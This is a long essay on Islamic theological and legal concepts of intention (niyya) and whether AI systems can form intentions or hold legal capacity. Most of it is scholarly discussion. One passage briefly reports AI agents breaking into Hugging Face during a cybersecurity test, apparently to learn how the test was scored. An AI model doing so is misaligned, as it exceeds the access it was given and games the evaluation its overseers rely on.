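### The Maturidi position

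The followers of al-Maturidi (d. 944), a theologian from Samarqand, took a position between the two schools. According to *Kalām, Humans and AI*, they held that people can discover God's existence and certain moral truths by reason, but need revelation for full guidance. They also held that people are truly the agents of their acts and that God creates those acts.

This view combines the most attractive part of each of the others, but it may only restate the problem, since it does not explain how an act can come wholly from God and still be a person's own. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210), an Ash'ari who avoided the idea of acquisition, admitted that the question was "at once obscure and deep". Some Shi'i theologians were content to choose their words carefully. Al-Mufid (d. 1022) was willing to say that people act, originate and produce, but not that they create, because he kept to the Qur'an's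 use of that word. He complained that the Mu'tazilis of Basra had broken with the consensus of Muslims by calling people creators.

A Maturidi's judgement of the sleeper depends on which moral truths reason can find. If reason can show that undeserved injury is bad, he can agree with 'Abd al-Jabbar, before consulting revelation, that the infant's death was an evil. He would still rely on revelation to determine the sleeper's duties and any penance.

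### Harm done by something that intends nothing

Suppose a wild bull tramples a second infant to death, and a rock falling from a cliff kills a third. Neither the bull nor the rock intended the death, but 'Abd al-Jabbar cannot treat them quite as he treats the sleeper.

'Abd al-Jabbar can call the sleeper's unintended act evil because the sleeper would have deserved blame for it if he had been awake. We can easily imagine him awake, since he was awake the day before. Applying the same test to the bull requires imagining it with a sound adult mind, and a creature with such a mind would probably no longer be a bull. The test makes no sense for the rock. It therefore becomes less useful as the thing that does the harm becomes less like a person.

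'Abd al-Jabbar could say that the rock did not act, because it has no power, and that whoever pushed it is responsible for the death. If nobody pushed it, God caused the death, and in 'Abd al-Jabbar's theology God does no evil. He argues that the suffering of innocent children is not an injustice because God will compensate them in the next life. Saleh doubts that many readers would accept this today, since an all-powerful God could surely reward children without hurting them first. The objection is serious, and it means that 'Abd al-Jabbar has to judge the same death differently depending on whether someone pushed the rock. He can fairly say that only God can make up for a death.

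The Ash'ari account is simpler. God has addressed no command to a sleeper, a bull or a rock, so none of the three has done evil. God created all three deaths, but He has done no evil either, because He is under no command. An Ash'ari denies only that anyone has done wrong. He can accept that the infants suffered and that their parents have lost them, and he can still require the sleeper to pay compensation, so the account is less callous than it sounds.

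A Maturidi would agree with the Ash'ari that God created the deaths. He could also agree with the Mu'tazili that people can see without revelation that such deaths are bad, if he thinks this is one of the truths reason can find.

In all three schools, what people did beforehand also matters. If the man knew that he thrashed about in his sleep and lay down beside the infant anyway, the lifted pen does not cover that decision, because he made it while awake. The same applies to someone who opened the bull's enclosure. The schools would differ over why he should have kept it shut. 'Abd al-Jabbar could say that the trampling was an evil he should have prevented, and an Ash'ari would say that God commands people to protect life. Neither would accept the bull's lack of intention as an excuse for letting it out.

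### Whether an act is permissible and what it shows about the doer

Modern philosophers make a similar distinction between acts and the people who do them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually praise or blame someone only if he had enough control over what he did and knew enough about it. 'Abd al-Jabbar's conditions of power and knowledge are close to these. Someone who meets neither condition can still have done something that nobody ought to do.

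Immanuel Kant (d. 1804) described a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant thought his conduct had no moral worth because he did not do it from duty. Yaqeen Institute's *The Idea of Justice in the Quran* reports a similar view from al-Isfahani, a medieval Muslim writer on ethics, who held that an outwardly just act is not truly just if the person does it for show, for worldly gain or out of fear of the sultan. Al-Isfahani's language is a little misleading because it suggests that Kant's customers received less than justice, when they paid the right price and the fault lies only in the shopkeeper.

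Other philosophers think intention can affect whether an act is permissible. Under the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed from Thomas Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, even though causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to stop his pain, knowing it could shorten his life, but may not give the same dose in order to kill him.

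T. M. Scanlon rejects this in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argues that whether an act is permissible normally depends on the reasons for and against it, and that the agent's intention mostly shows how well he weighed them. On this view, whether the doctor may give the morphine depends on factors such as how much pain the patient is in and whether the patient has agreed to the risk. If the doctor secretly hopes to inherit the patient's house, we have reason to think badly of him, but his hope doesn't justify withholding the morphine.

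Scanlon's view fits the morphine case better than the prostration case. The same injection relieves the same pain whatever the doctor hopes for, but whether a man may put his forehead to the ground in front of a statue depends on what he means by it. Scanlon accepts that an act's meaning sometimes affects whether it is permissible, and worship is an unusually clear example. 'Abd al-Jabbar's concept of the way an act occurs covers both cases, because that way can depend on the harm the act does or on what the doer means by it. *Good and Bad on the Balance of Justice*, a comparison of his ethical and legal norms, also questions the usual choice between judging acts by their consequences and by duties.

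### Which judgements need an intention

Praise has the strictest requirements for intention. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 6.2.1, "Human Freedom"* reports that 'Abd al-Jabbar thought people deserve praise for helping others without regard to themselves, but not for pursuing their own advantage. Some later Shi'i theologians were stricter and said that a person earns praise and reward for a duty only if he does it because it is a duty. They set no matching condition for blame, so a thief deserves blame even if he steals because he wants the money and never considers that theft is wrong.

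Blame therefore requires less than praise does. The person must have known, or been able to find out, what he was doing, and must have been able to avoid it, but he need not have wanted the harm. People can blame someone who drives a cart down a crowded street at night without a lamp and hits somebody, even if he sincerely hoped to hit nobody.

A sleeper or a rock can cause harm without intending it. Whether an act is permissible usually does not depend on intention. Exceptions include worship and lying, where the intention is part of the act. A person can fulfil some duties, such as repaying a debt, without intending to, but others, such as paying alms, require intention.

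The claim that an act without intention cannot be a moral act therefore holds for praise and reward, and mostly for blame, but not for harm. It also overlooks accidental good. If the sleeper had rolled onto a burning coal and put it out before the house caught fire, his family would have good reason to be glad, but it would not make sense to thank him.

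## Whether an AI system can form an intention

Suppose the man who pays his alms by program now tells it to find a deserving family and set the amount. It compares forty applications, rules out a family whose income is too high, and pays another. The sleeper who smothered an infant and the falling rock intended nothing. The program is harder to classify because it did something that looks like choosing.

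### Three senses of machine intention

Someone who asks whether the program intended the payment could mean any of three things. The first is whether its behaviour is goal-directed, so that it keeps working towards a result and changes course when blocked. The second is whether it has a will that the law recognises, so that its acceptance of an offer could complete a sale. The third is whether it can act for the sake of God, as niyya requires in worship.

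A being can have one of these without the others. A cat that steals a fish pursues a goal, but it cannot make a valid sale. A Christian merchant can sell his house, but he cannot normally form a valid intention for Muslim worship. *The Concept of al-’Ahliyyah and Takyif Fiqhiyy for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and Hamdan, 2024) explains that a child who understands what he is doing but has not reached puberty can pray validly and do things that only benefit him, such as accepting a gift, but cannot give his own property away. He can therefore direct an act to God before he can legally make a donation.

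In many disputes about AI, people confuse these questions. An engineer who says that a chess program intended to trap the queen usually means that this goal best explains its moves. A theologian who denies that the program has intentions may mean that it cannot worship, so both could be right.

### The argument from reason, soul and intention

*Kalām, Humans and AI* argues that present AI systems lack reason (*'aql*), soul (*nafs*), spirit (*ruh*) and intention, and so only simulate agency. Better engineering could overturn the steps in this argument that depend on how the systems work, but not those that depend on what a human being is.

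Part of the article's argument about reason depends on how well current systems perform. It says that language models use correlations in their training data to turn inputs into probable outputs, and that they are poor at causal reasoning, long-term memory and anything too unlike that data. Researchers have to check these claims again with each new system. The article itself mentions models that reason step by step, and others that simulate the results of an action before taking it. It also calls most present systems narrow, meaning that each does one specific task, but this is a poor description of the language models it discusses, which translate, summarise, write code and hold conversations.

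The article also cites *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), in which the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. People outside think he understands the messages. If Searle is right that he does not, a better rulebook would not change that, so the argument does not depend on how well a system performs. Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he does not.

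The article's other reason for denying that machines reason is theological. The Mu'tazilis thought of reason as the faculty with which people recognise God and tell good from evil. According to the article, AI systems have no orientation towards God, "at least currently". The article leaves open whether somebody could program one into them. A programmer could easily make a system mention God before every decision, but few people would call that recognising Him. A believer also learns the words from other people, so the difference must be that he understands and accepts them. The theological argument therefore still needs an account of understanding.

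The article's argument is weakest at the step about intention. According to the article, an act belongs to a person because it is connected to their intention and conscious choice, and AI outputs lack this connection even when they look like decisions. But the article offers no way to test for this connection. It also says that AI does not deliberate. The alms program did deliberate, if that means comparing options and rejecting some for reasons. If deliberation must also be conscious, the argument depends on consciousness, which the article traces to the soul.

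The claim about the soul is a view of human nature in which only God gives souls, so no engineer can make one. But parents do not make their child's soul either. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered a similar Christian objection by arguing that denying God could give a machine a soul would limit His power. An Ash'ari would find this hard to resist, because his school holds that created things have no powers of their own, so a brain is by nature no more suited to a will than a computer chip is. He could still reasonably reply that God has shown no sign of having given a machine a soul. A Mu'tazili who followed 'Abd al-Jabbar would first ask whether the machine was alive.

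The article also gives no settled answer on whether AI systems originate anything. It first casts doubt on whether they do so in the way people do, but its summary attributes origination (*ihdath*) to them and reserves creation (*khalq*) for God. Since the Mu'tazilis based responsibility on origination, something else must explain why machines that originate their outputs are not responsible. The article's explanation is that they lack intention, so its conclusion depends heavily on the weakest step in its argument.

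The article concludes that humans and machines differ in nature, not in degree. This does not fit well with its remarks that AI falls short "so far" or "at least currently", since newer models would not remove a difference in nature. The claim of a difference in nature works best for the soul, while the more cautious remarks suit reasoning and planning. The article therefore gives little reason to deny that AI systems pursue goals, but a much better reason to deny that they worship.

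### The heart as the seat of understanding

Jurists agree that niyya is in the heart. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, thinks that Muslims writing about AI have focused too much on the mind and neglected the heart (*qalb*), by which he means the part of a person that knows, judges right and wrong, and responds to God. In the Qur'an, people understand with their hearts. Some people in 7:179 have hearts but do not understand with them, and in 26:194, revelation comes down on Muhammad's heart. Abdelnour blames philosophy since Descartes for treating intelligence as calculation and the heart as a place for feelings.

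Abdelnour concludes that AI cannot truly understand anything, because it has no heart. If he is right, it cannot have niyya either. His conclusion follows from his premises, but he does not try to prove that a machine has no heart, for instance by finding something it cannot do. The heart in this sense is not a physical organ, so nobody can check for it by opening the machine. The verse about people who fail to understand with their hearts does not help, because it concerns people who have hearts, not a thing that seems to understand without one.

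Abdelnour's argument is more convincing about worship. He says that leading a prayer requires intention, consciousness of God and humble reverence, which only a conscious believer can have. A machine that recites the Qur'an perfectly is therefore not leading anyone in prayer. Abdelnour treats all three as conditions of a valid prayer. Most jurists are less strict and accept the prayer of a man who begins with the right intention but whose mind then wanders. Even so, the requirement of intention alone excludes the machine, unless someone can show that it believes in God and means to obey Him.

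Abdelnour also reports the view of Yusuf Çelik, who expects AI to surpass people in intelligence and power. Çelik thinks people are distinctive because they can respond to God's love through vulnerability, moral struggle and qualities such as mercy. Advances in machine reasoning would not threaten this view, because it does not rely on machines being bad at reasoning.

### Intention defined by what it does

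Many researchers who study AI agents define an intention by its role in producing behaviour. They often draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions as parts of plans. For example, a woman who intends to fly to Cairo on Friday looks for a ticket, turns down an invitation for that evening and stops considering other trips. This description does not include her feelings, and by the same standard a program has an intention if it settles on a goal, works out the steps and discards options that conflict with them. This definition is close to al-Muhasibi's first sense of niyya, resolving to do a particular act, but it leaves out the desire behind the act.

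Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that an AI system would need moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection to have an ethics of its own. None of these, as Lu defines them, requires consciousness. A system has moral intentionality if it aims to do right and avoid wrong on principles it worked out for itself. A self-driving car programmed to avoid pedestrians therefore lacks moral intentionality, as does a language model that refuses harmful requests because of constraints its makers imposed.

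Lu supports this by comparing two game-playing programs. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with rules people had written. AlphaGo and its successors learned Go partly or wholly by playing against themselves, and professional players began to study their moves. Observers were more willing to say that AlphaGo understood its game. Lu thinks people could one day have similar grounds for saying a machine has its own morality, but leaves open whether the machine would then be morally responsible.

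Lu applies the definition inconsistently. It is supposed to depend on what a system can do, not on how it does it, yet Lu excludes current language models partly because they work by predicting the next piece of text. If a model could derive and revise moral principles, its use of text prediction should not count against it.

The definition also fits worship badly. A Muslim who fasts because God commanded it is following a principle that he did not work out for himself. He seems to lack moral intentionality in Lu's sense, unless he first concluded by reasoning that he ought to obey God. The Mu'tazilis thought that people should reason this way, so they could perhaps accept the definition. For an Ash'ari, obedience to God's command makes an act good, so it would be strange to count that obedience against the worshipper.

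Other researchers try to measure intention from behaviour. In his doctoral thesis in computer science, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), Cano Córdoba proposes measures of "agency" and an "intention quotient" to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unintended harm. He and several colleagues had set out the idea in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023).

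Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. An investigator models the car and the street and calculates the probability of a collision under the most dangerous way of driving and under the safest. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the car's agency is the difference, 0.8, which shows how much the outcome depended on its driving. If the probability was 0.3 under the rules the car actually followed, its intention quotient is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. The car was driving much more like one avoiding the pedestrian than one trying to hit him, whereas a quotient close to 1 would suggest the opposite.

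This approach resembles that of a Hanafi judge, who infers a killer's intention from his choice of a knife. Both kinds of evidence can be misleading. If the designers forgot about pedestrians, the car might drive straight at one and get a high score even though nothing in its software represented him. Cano Córdoba's method therefore also involves checking how the car would have behaved in similar scenes. If it would have driven the same way on an empty street, it was probably not aiming at the pedestrian.

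Investigators can also look at what AI agents write while they work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

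Evidence of this kind can show which goal best explains what the agents did, and it supports predictions. For example, if the agents were trying to learn the scoring method, they would have had less reason to break in had they already known it. The evidence does not show that they felt any wish to know, and their written reasoning may not describe everything that produced their behaviour. It also does not bear on whether they could make a contract or pray. But it makes it hard to deny that AI systems have some kind of intention, so anyone who denies that they have intentions should say which kind they mean.

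### Moral agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a thing can be a moral agent without having mental states. They required that it can respond to its surroundings, change its state without being prompted, and change the rules that govern those changes. They called such a thing a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm.

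They softened this by separating accountability from responsibility. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of a good act, though nobody thinks it considered its duty. Similarly, a harmful program can be accountable for what it does, meaning that people may correct, isolate or delete it. It is not responsible in the sense of deserving blame, because that would require mental states.

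This definition is useful when hundreds of people have worked on a system and none of them intended the harm it causes. Even before they find anyone to blame, they can say that the system did something bad and has to change. But the definition is too broad. A heating controller that learns a family's habits, and could let a baby get dangerously cold, would meet all the conditions. Few parents would call it a moral agent, and calling it one would not help them repair it.

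The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) replied in *Computer Systems* that a moral agent must act from internal states such as beliefs and desires, and above all from an intention to act that arises from its freedom. She argued that a computer system can help or harm people but does not have such an intention. Some systems surprise their designers, but Johnson did not think this made them free in the way people are.

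She did, however, distinguish computers from rocks, because computers are directed at results. Designers build a system to do something, and users add purposes of their own. She called such systems moral entities because they are part of what people do. Abdelnour makes a related point with an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who claimed that low bridges over roads near New York were meant to keep out buses, and therefore the poorer people who rode them. Historians have since disputed the story, but it illustrates how a person's purpose can explain an object's design even though the object has no intentions.

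The alms program looks for deserving families because its designer and the man who uses it both wanted that, so Johnson's view fits it well. Her view fits less well when a system does something neither its designers nor its users wanted. Johnson can say the designers' choices explain what happened, and she would usually be right, but explaining the harm does not identify anyone who intended it. Floridi and Sanders can describe such a case more easily because they don't require an intention, so their disagreement with Johnson is mostly about how to judge and correct harmful systems. Neither side gives a jurist a reason to think that a machine can have niyya.

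### Proposals on legal capacity

In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it would give citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, and Japan gave a residence permit to a robot called Shibuya Mirai. Yunos and colleagues mention both cases. The European Parliament proposed that year that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but that humans should bear responsibility for the time being.

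Jurists discuss such proposals as a question of legal capacity, which they base on *dhimma*, the quality that allows a person to hold rights and owe debts. Altun (2023), in *Yapay Zekâ Üzerine Fıkhî Bir Analiz* ("A Juristic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence"), quotes the fourteenth-century theologian al-Taftazani, who said that an animal would have no duties even if it had reason, because it has no dhimma. If he is right, making software more intelligent does not bring it closer to legal capacity.

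Altun describes this refusal as one of four views on whether AI can be a responsible agent. Its supporters also argue that AI lacks the five senses, does not feel stress or joy, never reaches puberty and cannot grasp that snow is white. These arguments are weaker, because a blind man is still a responsible agent and engineers can give a machine a camera. Altun's account of dhimma is doubtful where he says all jurists agree that children lack it and cannot owe debts. Yunos and colleagues quote the Hanafi theorist al-Bazdawi, who reported a consensus that people are born with it. Al-Bazdawi's version fits the rule that a child must pay for a jar he breaks.

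Yunos and colleagues compare three possibilities for autonomous robots: no legal capacity, a limited legal personality, and the full legal capacity of an adult. They prefer the first, citing Qur'an 33:72, in which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse "the trust" that God offers them, and man accepts it. Jurists took the trust to include legal capacity and concluded that only human beings have this capacity. Al-Ghazali likewise held that people come under God's rulings because they are human.

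The Qur'an (51:56) says that God created jinn, who are invisible beings, as well as people to worship Him, and Muslim scholars generally hold that jinn are answerable for what they do. The claim that God gives duties only to human beings is therefore too broad. A better argument against treating machines as bearers of duties is that in revelation God addresses commands to people and jinn and never mentions machines, which no advance in engineering could change.

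The refusal matters in ordinary trade. Altun discusses shops in which cameras and sensors recognise customers, track what they take and charge their accounts. He thinks a purchase there seems invalid if the AI is a party to it, because the AI has no discernment, will or consent. Other jurists accept the purchase as an exchange by conduct, but he replies that such an exchange needs two people. He allows that the AI may be only a means of connecting the customer with a seller who has already fixed the price. This description is better because it attributes the consent to the seller, who can consent. Altun accepts a 2017 wedding in the United Arab Emirates for much the same reason. A robot showed the registrar on its screen and recorded the marriage, but the couple consented in front of witnesses.

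Yunos and colleagues see no legal obstacle to giving robots limited legal personality in future, and suggest deriving it from the old rules on slaves. The comparison has some appeal because a slave was property but could trade with his owner's permission. But a slave was also a human being who formed his own intentions when he traded, prayed or fasted. A court could use the old rules to decide whose property must cover a robot's debts, but applying them would not make the robot able to form intentions.

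In *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, Sitiris and Busari (2024) also deny that AI has the capacity of a natural person. They would give it an artificial personality and make its owner or operator vicariously liable for the damage it causes, as an employer is for an employee's mistakes. They argue that Islamic law permits whatever it does not expressly forbid, and that the public needs protection.

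One model that Sitiris and Busari suggest for restricting robots is interdiction (*hajr*), by which a judge stops someone from using his legal powers. Hanafis apply it to sane adults in three cases: a mufti who gives reckless rulings, an ignorant doctor, and a bankrupt who takes payment for hiring out transport that he cannot provide. The aim is sensible, but interdiction takes away legal powers that a person already has, and a robot has none. A government can ban a dangerous machine without it.

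They also consider whether a robot could have a guardian, like a child. A guardian looks after the child's interests and property until he grows up, and it is unclear what interests a robot has or what it would grow into. Livestock are a better comparison. Sitiris and Busari trace the rule that owners pay for what their animals damage at night, but not by day, to Muhammad's ruling about a camel that got into a garden. They explain that the ruling followed local custom, and infer that liability for AI should change as the ways people use it change.

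The camel's owner can be liable without the camel becoming a legal person, and the same could be true of a robot's owner. Legal personality would make a practical difference mainly if the robot had its own money to pay with. Yunos and colleagues report the argument that holding manufacturers liable for everything would discourage them from building useful robots. That may be a reason to set up a fund or require insurance, but it has no bearing on what the robot intends.

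### Why legal personality would not bring an intention

Companies already have legal personality. Yunos and colleagues explain that Western lawyers gave companies this status so that they could hold property and owe debts separately from their investors. Some Muslim jurists objected that only human beings have dhimma. Others found precedents in the state, the public treasury and the charitable endowment (*waqf*), whose property is separate from that of its founder, its manager and the people it supports. An endowment can own a mill and owe the miller his wages, but its manager has to decide how to run the mill. Infants, too, hold rights before they can form intentions, so the law already treats the ability to hold rights as separate from the ability to form intentions.

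Sitiris and Busari imagine a lawsuit against a robot that has injured someone. Lawyers could ask a human party about his experiences and beliefs, but for the robot they would ask about its programming, its data and how it reaches decisions. They would still have to ask these questions about the robot if the court called it a person.

Suppose a legislature made the alms program a legal person and let it keep a small fee from each payment in its own account. It could then own money, and a court could order it to compensate a family it had wrongly rejected. If it sent some of its own money to a poor family, the money would become theirs. But the payment would count as alms only if the program owed alms to God and intended to pay them, and the legislature could not make either true.

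## Supplying the intention for an act done by an agent, a hunting dog or a condition

A program might deliver a person's alms even though it owes none itself and cannot intend to pay them. Muslims have long paid alms through other people, and jurists worked out whose intention such a payment needs. They also let a hunter eat game that his dog killed out of his sight, and they hold a husband to a divorce that takes effect years later, when a condition he stated is met. In all these cases a person first intends something, and the result follows through someone or something else. The order is reversed when a man sells his neighbour's camel without asking and the owner approves the sale afterwards.

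### Alms paid through an agent

A Muslim may authorise an agent to pay his alms. Rabbani, in *if my dad paid zakat on my behalf*, cites the Damascus jurist Ibn 'Abidin (d. 1836) for the Hanafi rule that the payer needs the intention only when he appoints the agent. If a woman asks her father in March to pay her alms and he does so in May, she does not need to form the intention again. Hanafis even let a non-Muslim deliver a Muslim's alms, because the intention of the person who gave the instruction is the one that counts.

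The Shafi'i rule is similar. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office says that the owner's intention when he hands over the money is enough, though it is better for the agent to intend the payment as alms too. If the owner had no such intention, the agent's cannot replace it. The same applies when the owner pays an official alms authority. But classical Shafi'is allowed an owner to delegate the intention as well as the payment if the agent was fit to form one. In Shi'i law, the Office of Al-Sistani's *Islamic Laws* also requires the payer to form the intention when he gives the money to his agent.

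An owner cannot delegate the intention to a small child, but Shafi'i manuals allow the child to carry the money to a recipient the owner has named. The child may not choose the recipient. A program that pays a family its user has chosen is in much the same position as the child, while one that compares applications to decide who should be paid makes a choice these jurists did not allow the child to make.

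Organisations can act as agents too, according to Darul Iftaa's *Distributing Zakat Through an Agent*. The United Nations refugee agency asked the Tabah Foundation in Abu Dhabi whether it could collect alms. UNHCR (2021) reports that Tabah consulted several jurists and said yes, as long as the agency met the basic requirements of one legal school, and recommended the Hanafi school. An organisation, unlike its staff, has no heart in which to form an intention, so such rulings are easiest to explain if the donor's intention makes the payment valid.

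The payment can still fail even if the payer's intention was sound. In *Can a representative of Zakaat discharge the Zakaat given to him at his own discretion?*, Bassa considers a case in which Zayn gives Ashraf alms to pass on to Jamaal, but Ashraf gives them to Ali. Zayn's alms remain unpaid, and Ashraf is responsible for getting them to Jamaal. Jordan's General Iftaa' Department quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Shirazi (d. 1083) for the same principle, that an agent may not go beyond the authority the payer gave him. Hanafis let a poor agent keep the alms only if the payer told him to put the money wherever he liked.

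When an agent pays alms for you, your intention makes the payment alms, and his matters only in determining whose money he has given away. In an example from The Jamiat's *Concluding The Paying of Zakaat*, a South African manual, you give a man two rand to pass on as alms, and he gives a poor person two rand of his own. This fulfils your duty if he still has your coin and intends to take it in exchange. It does not if he has already spent your coin or never thought of taking it, even though the poor person still receives two rand.

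### Pilgrimage by proxy

A woman told Muhammad that her father was too old to sit on a camel and asked whether she could make the pilgrimage for him. He said she could. Most jurists allow a proxy for someone who is dead or permanently unable to travel, but their rule on intention differs from the one for alms. The proxy himself must intend the pilgrimage for the person he represents when he enters the sacred state. If he intends it for himself, it counts as his own, and Hanafis make him return the money he received for the journey.

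The difference probably comes from what the agent contributes. Someone delivering alms moves money that still belongs to the owner, and anyone can deliver it. But a proxy pilgrim worships with his own body, and an old man at home cannot be in the sacred state for him.

An act may not count for another person even if the one performing it clearly intends it to. Muhammad heard a man declare that he was making the pilgrimage for someone called Shubruma, and told him to make his own first. Shafi'is and Hanbalis conclude that a man who has never made the pilgrimage cannot make it for another. If he tries, it counts as his own. Hanafis accept such a pilgrimage as valid for the other person but disapprove of it.

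A small child cannot perform the pilgrimage as someone's proxy, since he cannot form the intention. Hanafis accept a boy close to puberty who understands what he is doing, while many other jurists want an adult for an obligatory pilgrimage. But a small child can be a pilgrim himself, like the boy whose mother held him up to Muhammad. The child's guardian forms the intention for him, which puts him in the sacred state, and then carries him around the Kaaba. The child will still owe a pilgrimage when he grows up.

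Hanafis debated whether companions can enter the sacred state on behalf of an adult who faints on the road before entering it himself. Abu Hanifa said they could, because a man who joins a travelling party implicitly asks its members to help with whatever he cannot do. Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani thought the implied request did not extend this far. All three accepted it if he had explicitly told a companion beforehand, "If I faint or fall asleep, enter it for me."

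### A sacrifice slaughtered for its owner

Muslims who can afford it sacrifice an animal at the festival that falls during the pilgrimage season. The owner may have someone else slaughter it. On his last pilgrimage Muhammad brought a hundred camels, slaughtered sixty-three himself and left the rest to 'Ali. Under Shafi'i law, the owner may form his intention when he hands the animal over or when the slaughterer cuts its throat, and the slaughterer need not know that it is a sacrifice.

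In *The Fiqh of mechanical slaughter*, ul Haq (2012) says that the slaughterer must understand what slaughter is, which excludes insane people and very young children. Some Shafi'is exclude all children. The slaughterer must also say the invocation himself. If he deliberately stays silent, someone else's invocation does not count. He must say it for the slaughter, and if he mentions God only as a pious remembrance or to bless the start of his day's work, the meat is unlawful.

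The slaughterer makes the animal lawful to eat, and the owner's intention makes it a sacrifice. If a mistake by the slaughterer makes the slaughter unlawful, the owner's intention cannot repair it, because only a lawful slaughter can become an act of worship.

Hanafis accept a sacrifice when the only mistake is about whose animal it is. If two men each slaughter the other's sheep by mistake, both sacrifices count and neither man owes anything. Strict analogy would make each man liable for killing the other's sheep. Hanafis depart from it because each owner had already set his sheep aside for sacrifice and would presumably have welcomed help with the slaughter.

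### The trained hunting dog

Unlike an arrow, a hunting dog can chase something else, stop for a rest or set off without its owner. 'Adi ibn Hatim, a Companion who hunted with dogs, asked Muhammad what he could eat. In the version on IslamContent, Muhammad told him to eat what his trained dogs caught, even if they killed it, provided that he had released them and mentioned God's name and that no outside dog had joined in. Sacred Texts' *Hadith 1:175* explains that an outside dog matters because 'Adi had said God's name only over his own. It adds that 'Adi should leave the game if his dog eats from it, because the dog has hunted "for itself".

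Training is meant to prevent that. Informed Comment's *Hunting*, which reproduces Hughes's account of mostly Hanafi law, counts a dog as trained once it has caught game three times without eating any, though it may drink the blood. A hawk is trained when it comes to its master's call. The Office of Al-Sistani has no objection to a dog that habitually eats the prey before its owner arrives, but it excludes one that habitually stops the owner from taking the prey, as a precaution that Al-Sistani's followers must observe. The tests differ, but each could show whether the animal is working for its owner. *Tawjīh wa-tanbīh ilā hūāt al-ṣayd wa-muḥibbīh* (2003), an Arabic guide for hunters, reports that most scholars extend the permission from dogs to birds, cheetahs and even lions.

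The hunter supplies the intention and the invocation when he releases the dog. Jurists disagree about an omitted invocation in hunting just as they do in slaughter, except that Ahmad ibn Hanbal, according to ul Haq, was stricter about hunting and excused a slaughterer who forgot but not a hunter. Al-Shafi'i thought the invocation was only recommended in both cases, so in his view omitting it does not make the meat unlawful.

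The hunter must intend to hunt, but under Hanafi law he need not choose a particular animal. ul Haq quotes a ruling from *al-Fatawa al-Hindiyya*, a seventeenth-century Indian collection, that if a man sends his dog after one gazelle and it catches another, or several, he may eat them all with a single invocation, as long as the dog stays on the course he sent it on. Malik, however, held that a hunter who sends his dog after a particular animal may eat only that one, because he did not aim at the others.

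Ordinary slaughter is much less flexible. If a man says the invocation over one sheep and then slaughters another, the second is unlawful, though he may change knives. The rule is reversed for arrows. A hunter may eat whatever animal his arrow hits, but he must repeat the invocation if he changes arrows. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama explained that a hunter cannot fix the invocation on one wild animal, so the law attaches it to the weapon. He added that changing arrows might be allowed by analogy with the knife.

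This gives the dog some freedom within the hunter's intention, but the release can end. Al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, considers a dog that kills its prey and lies on the carcass for a long time. If another animal passes and the dog kills that too, the hunter may not eat the second animal, because the dog's rest ended the release. But when a cheetah crouches in the grass before it springs, the release continues, because the cheetah is waiting in order to hunt.

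The dog's killing replaces the hunter's own only when he cannot reach the game in time to slaughter it. Malik's *Muwatta'* says that if he could have slaughtered the game while it was alive in the dog's jaws, but left it there until the dog killed it, he may not eat it.

### The dog that sets off unsent

In a hadith that Thaqalayn reproduces, someone asked the Shi'i imam Ja'far al-Sadiq (d. 765) about a dog that got loose and killed its prey before the owner caught up. He said that the owner could not eat the prey. Ameenpuri's modern Sunni fatwa, *Hunting Dog Catching Prey on Its Own*, allows game that a dog catches on its own only if the hunter reaches the animal while it is still alive and slaughters it himself.

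The ruling is less clear if the owner sees the dog running, says God's name and shouts to urge the dog on. If the dog ignores him, the ruling does not change. If it runs faster, Hanafis and Hanbalis allow him to eat the game, but most Shafi'is do not. The Office of Al-Sistani tells his followers to avoid eating the game as a precaution, even if the call made the dog speed up.

Hanafis argue that the dog's setting off has no legal weight because it is only an animal's movement, so the owner's shout is the first human act in the chase and can serve as a release. But Hanafis do not let a shout override a release that someone has already made. So if a Zoroastrian, whose slaughter is unlawful for Muslims, sends a dog and a Muslim urges it on, the game is unlawful. If the roles are reversed, the game is lawful.

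Shafi'is reply that the dog's own start and the owner's shout both contributed to the kill. The first would make the meat unlawful and the second lawful, and when both are present they follow the prohibition. This is closer to what Muhammad told 'Adi, since a catch is also spoiled if an extra dog that nobody sent joins in. But the Hanafi view fits some chases better. If a dog is trotting after a hare with no hope of catching it, and sprints only when its master shouts, it catches the hare largely because of him. The owner can avoid the dispute by stopping the dog and sending it out again with the invocation.

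### A divorce that waits for a condition

Suppose a husband says to his wife, "If you enter your brother's house, you are divorced." Most Sunni jurists hold that he cannot withdraw these words, and that she is divorced when she enters the house, even if he is asleep at the time or has forgotten that he said them.

If a husband declares that his wife is divorced if she enters a house, and he has lost his reason by the time she enters, Hanafis still say that the divorce takes effect, although an insane man cannot validly pronounce an immediate divorce. Shafi'is reach the same result because they say that the husband's words were already the cause of the divorce and the condition only delayed its effect. On this account, he needed a sound mind only when he spoke.

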